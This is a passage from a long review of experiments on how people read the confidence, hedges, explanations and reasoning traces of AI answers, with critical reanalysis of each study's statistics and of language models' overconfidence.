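*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of a model's confidence its text conveys to readers. The study used answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and answers from GPT-4o-mini to short trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's explanation of its answer, but no confidence figure, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The first experiment had 122 participants, about 40 for each model, who each judged 40 answers.

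The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this as the token probability of the chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, people's estimates | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
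|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' token probabilities distinguished them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also much worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated how often the answers were right. The calibration gap was small on the trivia questions, so those results mostly show that people were worse at telling which answers were right.

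The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions right, but 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who knew the 85% figure and gave it for every answer would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 50% of the selected questions right and 51% of the full set.

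The explanations were also unlikely to reveal doubt, because the prompt included the model's answer and asked the model to explain it. A model that follows this instruction will argue for its answer even if the answer's token probability was low. The same model might have hedged more in an ordinary chat.

### Longer explanations and different wording

In a second experiment, 179 other participants judged answers written in nine styles. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and combined each wording with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model.

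People gave the lowest estimates when the model wrote that it was not sure and the highest when it wrote that it was sure. They also gave higher estimates after short explanations than after none, and higher still after long ones.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real effect. The researchers conclude that people use length as a shortcut. But the longer explanations also contained more reasons, and people may have responded to those. A reader who doesn't know the subject can see that an answer comes with reasons without being able to check them. An experiment would have to add words without adding reasons to separate the two effects.

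### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the two by keeping only the ratings in which they happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

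For GPT-3.5, matched wording lowered the ECE of people's estimates from 0.264 with the ordinary explanations to 0.150, and raised AUROC from 0.589 to 0.694. Both measures also improved for the other two models. Across the three, matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUROC between people and models.

These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than with the ordinary explanations. A third experiment, with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations, gave similar results. However, nobody in these experiments used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence. People might pay more attention to the wording once they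 learned that it was informative.

Matched wording improved participants' judgement of the AI, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better source. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

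### Hedges when people can check the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could search the internet. Three groups saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine called "AI system A", and a fourth had no AI. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

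One of the three AI groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
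|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" have stronger effects than impersonal ones such as "It's not clear", but the evidence for this is weak. The group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the group without hedges on all four measures, while the group with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any. But when the two hedged groups were compared directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly. Within the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for answers without a hedge to 70.9% for answers with one. The fall in the first-person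 group was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not significant.

Lower agreement with the AI is an improvement only if people reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
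|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Impersonal hedges made people reject 15.2 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers, but also 11.7 points more of its right ones, so much of their effect was to reduce reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong. First-person hedges were more selective, increasing rejection by 8.4 points for wrong answers and only 3.0 points for right ones. Over-reliance remained common with both kinds of hedge. Because the questions were yes-or-no, anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. People without any AI were right on 64.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, well above the figure for people who saw either kind of hedge.

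The random hedges were probably selective because they prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, 34% reported using their own internet search for answers with a hedge, compared with 23% for answers without one. In the impersonal group, people spent 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedge and 1.84 minutes on the others. Someone who checks will usually keep a right answer and has a chance of finding the error in a wrong one.

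Whether a hedge helps also depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Let *q* be that probability, *g* the gain in people's accuracy from hedging a wrong answer, and *l* the loss from hedging a right one. The expected change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-q)\,g - q\,l,$$

which is positive only when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With the differences in the table, an impersonal hedge helps if the answer is less than about 57% likely to be right, and a first-person hedge if it is less than about 74% likely. These thresholds are rough, because the estimates behind them are uncertain and people might react differently to a more accurate system. But they show that an AI that was wrong half the time gave hedges a favourable test. On an answer that is 90% likely to be right, either hedge would be expected to make people less accurate.

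The finding that people did best with no AI also depends on how often the AI was right. When it was right, people who saw its answers without hedges got 88.5% of the questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without the AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If those rates stayed the same, access to the AI would improve accuracy once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time.

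### Explanations for wrong answers

Most chatbots give reasons with their answers, which could either help users spot mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. The first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues can't show which, because everyone in it saw an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a newer model, GPT-4o. The 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no general-knowledge questions with help from a fictional AI called "Theta", half of whose answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

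When the AI's answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The explanation also made people more confident in their final answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. It reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when the AI was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

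People agreed with the wrong answers more often than with the right ones, even without an explanation. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed, which probably explains the result. An error that contradicts common belief might be easier to catch.

Two features reduced agreement with wrong answers. When there was no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, while agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, so they may have checked a few answers or taken hints from the links themselves. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which happened in three of the 12 wrong answers' explanations. One included the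 claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half.

### Do reasoning traces help people catch errors?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reading a model's working, or reasoning trace, helps people catch errors. High-school graduates judged answers by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

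There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
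| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In every group, people rejected between 42% and 53% of the wrong answers, about as many as they would have by guessing.

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust, and write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute this to the group's limited knowledge of the subject, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have had similar knowledge.

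The share of wrong answers that people accepted is a more direct measure of over-reliance. It was four points higher with the one-sided argument than with no explanation, unchanged with the full trace, and seven points lower with arguments on both sides. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, or somewhat more because each person made several judgements. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any of the explanations, including the two-sided arguments the researchers favour, changed how often people accepted wrong answers. The clearest difference is that people accepted more of the right answers when they saw the full trace.

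The helpfulness ratings better support the researchers' concern. After each answer, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they did not find the trace helpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct, compared with 56% when they found it helpful.

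### Prepared answers and fictional systems

In all four studies, the researchers prepared the answers in advance. This let them show the same answer with and without a hedge or an explanation, but some of the answers differ from what a chatbot would normally produce. For the Theta experiment, they told ChatGPT which answer to defend, even when it was wrong. A model's explanation of its own mistake might be more or less convincing. The errors in the medical experiment were Copilot's own, but the researchers added the hedges, so that experiment can show how people react to a hedge but not whether a real assistant hedges when it should.

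Participants also could not continue the conversation. Most of those who saw an answer from Theta without an explanation wanted to ask something else. With a real chatbot, they could have asked for reasons or challenged the answer, which might have reduced the difference between answers with and without explanations.

A fictional name keeps out opinions about a particular product, but in real use those opinions may affect how people read the same words. Someone who has found ChatGPT reliable for years might ignore a hedge that made a participant doubt "AI system A". Hedging half of all answers is also unusual, and people might take a rarer hedge more seriously. The experiments on Theta and on hedges each lasted about 20 minutes or less and had only eight questions, so they can't show whether people would stop noticing hedges after weeks of use.

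## What happens to decisions when the displayed confidence is wrong?

A percentage or a label leaves less room for interpretation than a hedge, but it helps people only if it is accurate. The most direct test of a misleading figure is the city-photograph study by Li and colleagues, described in the first section. The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant.

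### The same accuracy with three levels of confidence

Li and colleagues randomly divided 126 people into three groups of 42. The AI's advice improved answers in every group, but it helped most when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy.

| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
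| Switched to the AI's answer, as a share of its right answers | 16.7% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, as a share of its wrong answers | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The last of the three switching rates is the study's measure of over-reliance, which was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Li and colleagues report under-reliance as the share of right answers that people did not switch to, which was 73% in the calibrated group. That figure is high partly because it includes every photograph on which the person had already chosen the right city and had no reason to switch. If the rates covered only disagreements, the calibrated group would have switched 27% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, which could not average 57%.

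Per 100 photographs, of which the AI got 70 right and 30 wrong, the calibrated group switched to a right answer about 19 times and to a wrong one 8 or 9 times. In the overconfident group, inflated confidence raised the number of switches to a wrong answer to 12, but switches to a right answer stayed at about 19. Deflated confidence cut switches to a right answer to 12 in the underconfident group without preventing mistakes, as there were still 9 switches to a wrong answer.

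The overconfident group may have had few corrections left to make. People working without the AI got 65.1% of the photographs right. If that was also their success rate on the photographs that the AI got right, following the AI could have corrected a mistake on only about 24 in every 100 photographs, and the calibrated group already corrected 19 of those. The overconfident group had more room to make additional switches to wrong answers.

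Li and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing an effect through intermediate steps, and concluded that over-reliance and changes in adoption fully account for the harm from overconfidence. This result adds little, because the over-reliance and adoption rates already count almost all the switches in answers that change accuracy.

The overconfident group gained 4.7 points less than the calibrated group (95% interval 1.4 to 7.9), but its members still did better on average with the AI than without it. If each group started near 65%, the calibrated group finished at about 77% and the other two at about 72%, all above the AI's own 70%.

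The simple user from the first section follows the AI whenever the figure shown is above their own accuracy, and this rule predicts much of the behaviour here. Individual figures varied by up to 15 points around each group's average, so the overconfident AI never showed less than 65%, which is about how often people were right on their own. A person of average ability who took the figures at face value would therefore have followed it nearly every time. If the figures were spread evenly over their ranges, the same person would have followed the calibrated AI in 67% of disagreements and the underconfident one in 33%. The observed rates were 70% for the overconfident AI, 57% for the calibrated one and 40% for the underconfident one. They fall in the predicted order but are closer together, so people responded to the figures less strongly than the rule predicts.

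### Why so few people noticed

After ten practice photographs, participants read definitions of "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident" and chose the one that fitted their AI. Of the people with the overconfident AI, 26% chose correctly, fewer than the one-third expected from guessing.

Participants had almost no way to tell whether the AI's displayed confidence was accurate. The practice round gave no feedback, so their only clue was how often the AI agreed with them. The switching rates imply that it disagreed with them on about half of the photographs, but someone who disagrees with an AI that shows 80% confidence can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong.

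Feedback on ten photographs would not have helped much either. An AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in 32% of such rounds, and seven is the typical score for an AI that is right 70% of the time. A user would need feedback on many more answers to detect a gap of ten percentage points.

Asking participants how much they trusted the AI's predictions also did not reveal the problem. Average trust was between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups, although the rate of switching after a disagreement ranged from 40% to 70%.

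### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment, with another 126 people, to test whether telling people about an AI's overconfidence helps when they can't detect it themselves. Before the practice round, participants read a message describing their AI as unconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident and explaining the term. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. After each practice photograph, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the round they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. The main task was the same as before.

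About 74% of the people with the overconfident AI now identified it as overconfident. This mostly measures whether they remembered the message on the page, which had described the AI as overconfident a few minutes earlier.

| With the message and feedback | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
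| Switched to the AI's answer, as a share of its right answers | 19.7% | 27.3% | 19.6% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, as a share of its wrong answers | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

With the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%, close to the calibrated group's rate. But people also turned down more good advice. Per 100 photographs, they switched to a wrong answer about three fewer times and to a right answer about five fewer times. These changes roughly cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy rose only from 7.2 to 8.0 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

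The trade-off arises because the warning makes people trust all the AI's advice less without showing them which advice is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a general loss of trust can lead people to reject many correct answers. The randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment had a similar effect, although they at least applied to particular answers.

The warned group overcorrected. Subtracting ten points from every figure would have turned the overconfident display into the calibrated one, so people who did this should have behaved like the calibrated group. That group switched after 59% of disagreements, but the warned group switched after only 46%.

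The wording of the message may have contributed. It did not include the size of the error, and its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted those 20 points from a typical confidence of 80% would get 60%, below the 65% accuracy that people achieved alone, and would reasonably reject the advice. The feedback on overall accuracy could have corrected this overestimate of the gap, but only for someone who compared it with the average of the ten confidence figures.

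Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, about the same level as in the group with the overconfident AI. A misleading example can't explain this reaction. People were told that the AI was better than it claimed, with the example of one that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. They should have followed it more, but the rate of switching after a disagreement rose by only four points, which was not significant. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. Seeing the AI make mistakes in practice is probably not the main reason trust fell, because the calibrated AI was wrong equally often and trust in its predictions barely changed.

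These results don't rule out that warnings help. The change of 0.8 points has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +4, and a gain of four points would have closed most of the gap between the overconfident and calibrated groups in the first experiment. The two experiments also recruited their samples separately. In the overconfident group, 12% of people had a master's degree in the first experiment and 36% in the second, and such differences might have affected how people used the advice.

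The comparison within the second experiment is more reliable because Li and colleagues assigned those groups at random. Even with a warning and feedback, people using the overconfident AI gained 4.5 points less than people using the calibrated one, with an interval from 1.3 to 7.8. The warning left most or all of the harm in place. Anyone who knows enough about an AI's average error to warn people could lower the displayed confidence instead, and the calibrated groups' results suggest that this would help more.

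### Labels that match the answer and labels that do not

The percentages in the photograph study were wrong on average, while a second study changed which answers were shown with high confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer with an Italian label meaning "highly confident", "moderately confident" or "slightly confident", and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people had been right only about 26% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

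Fregosi and colleagues called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Eight puzzles had calibrated answers, seven had miscalibrated ones, and five had answers labelled medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by two points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). They conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

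However, calibration usually describes many answers together rather than a single one. A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Under the puzzle study's definition, each of those errors would count as miscalibrated.

The difference between the two sets of puzzles is closer to one of discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the eight matching puzzles, every right answer had a higher label than every wrong one, which would give an AUROC of 1. On the other seven, the order was reversed, which would give an AUROC of 0. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity. In their experiment, people made better decisions when an AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers more clearly. They also identify conditions in which a less accurate AI with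 better discrimination helps people more than a more accurate one. The puzzle results support the same conclusion about discrimination, but they provide little evidence about an AI whose confidence figures are all somewhat too high.

The results also provide less independent evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. Fregosi and colleagues separately report that over-reliance was higher with miscalibrated confidence and higher with high confidence. They measure over-reliance with an odds ratio that rises as more people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Their measure of under-reliance rises as more people keep a wrong answer when the AI offers a right one.

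| | Matching label | Mismatched label | High label | Low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (odds ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Under-reliance (odds ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 5.96 |

The over-reliance figures are identical because they describe the same cases. Over-reliance is possible only when the AI is wrong, and the mismatched labels on wrong answers were always the high ones. Under-reliance is possible only when the AI is right, where the mismatched labels were the low ones, and those figures are nearly identical too. Each row therefore contains a single finding, that people followed the AI more when its label was high.

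### How much can the labels explain?

That one tendency is enough to produce the headline result. Suppose that people follow the AI with probability *h* when the label is high and *l* when it is low, whether or not the answer is right. Let *a* be the share of people who are right before they see the advice, and suppose that the AI is right on half of the puzzles in each set. On matching puzzles, people who were wrong gain by following right answers with high labels, and people who were right lose by following wrong answers with low labels. On mismatched puzzles, the labels trade places. The changes in accuracy are

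$$\Delta_{\text{match}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[h(1-a) - l\,a\bigr], \qquad \Delta_{\text{mismatch}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[l(1-a) - h\,a\bigr]$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta_{\text{match}} - \Delta_{\text{mismatch}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - l)$$

The gap between the gains on the two sets of puzzles is half the difference in how often people follow high and low labels, however good they are at the puzzles. The observed gap of 18 points corresponds to a difference of 36 points. If *a* is 26%, people who follow high labels 64% of the time and low labels 28% of the time would gain 20 points on one set and two on the other, as observed.

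These rates are only illustrative, because the answers in each set were probably not split exactly equally between right and wrong, and in a set of seven they can't be. But they show that people can produce such results just by taking the labels seriously, without any sense of whether the AI's confidence is justified.

Mismatched labels did no harm on average because most people were wrong to begin with and had few right answers to lose. By the same calculation, if 60% had been right at first and had responded to the labels in the same way, matching labels would have raised accuracy by about four points, and mismatched labels would have lowered it by about 14. The finding that misleading confidence brings "minimal" gains applies only to people who find the task very hard. The same labels could make people who know the subject fairly well much less accurate.

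Fregosi and colleagues propose that participants partly sensed when the AI's confidence did not match its correctness. They point out that people rated the AI's help as more useful on puzzles where the two matched, at 2.21 out of 4 compared with 2.09 on the others. The confidence labels alone could also explain this difference. Usefulness averaged 2.48 with a high label and 1.87 with a low one, so the average for each set depends on how many high labels it contained. If five of the eight matching puzzles and three of the seven others had high labels, people who responded only to the label would give average ratings of 2.25 and 2.13, the same difference of 0.12.

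The puzzles themselves may also have influenced the results. Everyone saw the same 20 puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same advice and the same label. If a wrong answer with a high label looked especially plausible, people might have accepted it whatever the label was. The intervals around the results are narrow because many people took part, but only 15 puzzles had a high or low label, so a few unusual ones could have a considerable effect. People followed wrong advice less often with a medium label than with a low one (odds ratios of 0.07 and 0.14). This is a hint that the puzzles mattered, since the label alone should have had the opposite effect, although the intervals overlap.

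The order of the puzzles could also matter. The first three never had a wrong answer or a mismatched label, because the researchers didn't want people to lose trust in the AI at the start. This may have taught participants to trust the labels. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order and items may have affected the results, and recommend randomising them. The photograph study is less vulnerable to these problems because it compared groups of people instead of groups of questions.

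### Can inflated confidence improve decisions?

Not every experiment has shown that calibration helps. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used predictions from real but small neural networks. In one task, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each one.

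One group saw the network's original probabilities, while another saw probabilities that the researchers had recalibrated on past data. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. The original errors were similar to or somewhat smaller than the ten-point gap in the photograph study. Recalibration had no significant effect on people's trust in the model or on how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

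This is weaker evidence against the photograph study than it seems, because Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and decisions. A correlation shows whether people were more likely to cancel when the predicted chance of rain was higher. It would not change if every prediction rose by ten points and people cancelled more often as a result. Recalibration usually raises or lowers predictions without changing their order, so a correlation is a poor way to detect its effect. Nizri and colleagues also don't report whether recalibration led to better decisions, such as fewer loans to people who later defaulted.

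The researchers did find an effect when they deliberately made the calibrated probabilities more extreme. They started from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, in which people treat a probability *p* as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ at 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans, people would treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore applied an approximate inverse of this formula, so that a true probability of 79% would be displayed as roughly 90%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed these altered figures significantly more closely than the calibrated ones.

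The altered display was overconfident by the usual definition, but the researchers intended it to give people an accurate impression. It is uncertain whether it did. Spreading the predictions further apart can by itself raise the correlation between predictions and decisions, because people find it easier to respond consistently to large differences between predictions than to small ones. Decisions can also match predictions more closely without improving.

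Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported a more direct benefit in 2022. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, presenting an AI as more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This need not contradict the photograph study, because inflated confidence makes people follow advice more often, which helps if they would otherwise follow it too rarely.

On the logic puzzles, people probably did follow the AI too seldom. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored 50%. Participants scored 26% on their own. After seeing the AI's answers, they scored about 46% on the puzzles with matching labels and 28% on those with mismatched ones, or 38% over both sets. If the AI had put a high label on every answer and people had still followed high labels 64% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by about 15 points, compared with 11 on average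 for an equal mix of matching and mismatched labels. Those high labels would have been extremely overconfident, but they would have done less harm than labels that were often the wrong way round.

The effect of overconfidence depends on who is using the AI. In the photograph study, people were nearly as accurate as the AI, so they had many right answers to lose, and inflated confidence reduced the benefit of advice. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject has less to lose from following an overconfident AI than someone who knows it moderately well. This doesn't mean labels should always show high confidence, because people might well stop believing them.

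### No comparison with a display without confidence

Neither the photograph study nor the puzzle study had a group that saw the AI's answers without any confidence figure or label, so neither shows whether an inflated figure is better than none. That comparison matters to product designers because hiding the confidence is much easier than calibrating it. The overconfident display in the first photograph experiment raised accuracy by 7.2 points, but the same advice without a figure might have raised it by five points or by ten.

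Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared showing people a model's confidence with not showing it. According to Nizri and colleagues, the experiment found that showing confidence helped people adjust their trust in the model, but wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made together. One reason was that people may not have enough knowledge beyond the model's to make up for its errors. If accurate figures sometimes don't improve decisions, inflated ones could easily make them worse, but the experiment didn't test that.

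The simulated advice also limits what we can learn about chatbots from these studies. Researchers wrote both AIs' answers and confidence in advance, and the advice was only a city or a puzzle answer. A language model would usually add an explanation, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of the displayed confidence. The ten-point error in the photograph study is also much smaller than the 25-point average on the law-school test's logic puzzles. A larger error might mislead people more often, or it might be easier to notice.

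A mistake about a photograph or a puzzle has no serious consequences, so participants had little reason to look for errors. Fregosi and colleagues warn that miscalibrated confidence could lead doctors to follow bad advice or ignore good advice, but their experiment included no doctors or medical decisions. Professionals might check a confident answer more carefully because they are responsible for the result, or accept it more readily because they are short of time.

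Participants in both studies also made their main decisions without finding out whether the AI had been right. Someone deciding whether to sign a contract may likewise not find out for years, but users often learn within a day whether a weather forecast or a piece of code was right. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether people given such feedback can learn how reliable an AI's confidence is.

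## Does a model's overconfidence make its users more sure of themselves?

People often act on an answer they accept, and how much money or work they commit depends on how sure they are. Advice can therefore mislead people by making them too sure, even when it improves their answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured people's confidence before and after they saw real answers from language models. They also compared advice with a confidence figure to advice without one, which the photograph and puzzle studies did not do.

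### Models and people on the same questions

Sun and colleagues combined entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to create 10,000 yes-or-no questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. For example, if one entry places a writer in Kyoto and another places Kyoto in Japan, the question can be whether the writer is in Japan. Five models overestimated their accuracy on these questions by 22 to 59 percentage points.

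The fairest comparison with people uses 2,000 of the questions, which the researchers checked by hand for ambiguity. Each of 545 people answered ten of them and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Under the payment rule, they earned the most by reporting their honest estimates.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 points |
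| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 62% | 95% | +33 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 62% | 85% | +24 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | +15 |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but far less overconfident. They admitted they were guessing on about 35% of their answers by reporting 50% confidence.

GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time, so it would have been 15 points overconfident even if it had stated 50% confidence every time. o1's result is better here than on the full set of 10,000 questions, where it got 73% right and was 22 points overconfident, so unclear questions may account for some of the overconfidence on the full set. In the Carnegie Mellon study that Bittel describes, people and chatbots had similar success rates, and both were overconfident beforehand.

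### Why the models' overconfidence grew as their confidence fell

Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship between confidence *c* and accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = A - \beta\,(1 - c)$$

Here *A* is the accuracy of answers given with 100% confidence, and β is how many points accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. Overconfidence at any level is then

$$c - \text{accuracy} = (1 - A) + (\beta - 1)(1 - c)$$

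If β is above 1, overconfidence grows as confidence falls. If it is below 1, overconfidence shrinks.

| | β | Overconfidence at 100% | Overconfidence at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 16 points | 33 points |
| o1 | 2.61 | 8 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.55 | 16 | 22 |
| People | 0.52 | 19 | 14 |

When people were completely sure, they were as overconfident as the models. When they stated 50% confidence, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident.

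Sun and colleagues attribute the models' pattern of overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate what they know. A person who recognises the name of a Roman emperor may still realise that they know little Roman history. But the researchers argue that a model has nothing to alert it to facts missing from its training data, and that this problem gets worse on unfamiliar topics.

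The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the models use too little of the scale. The slope of a fitted line depends on two things:

$$\beta = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma_c}$$

β is the correlation *r* between confidence and correctness, multiplied by the ratio of the spread in correctness to the spread in confidence. The correlation was about 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for people, so GPT-4o's confidence was, if anything, slightly more informative. The spread in correctness was nearly the same for both. Most of the fivefold difference in β comes from the spread in confidence, which had a standard deviation of 20 points for people and less than six for GPT-4o.

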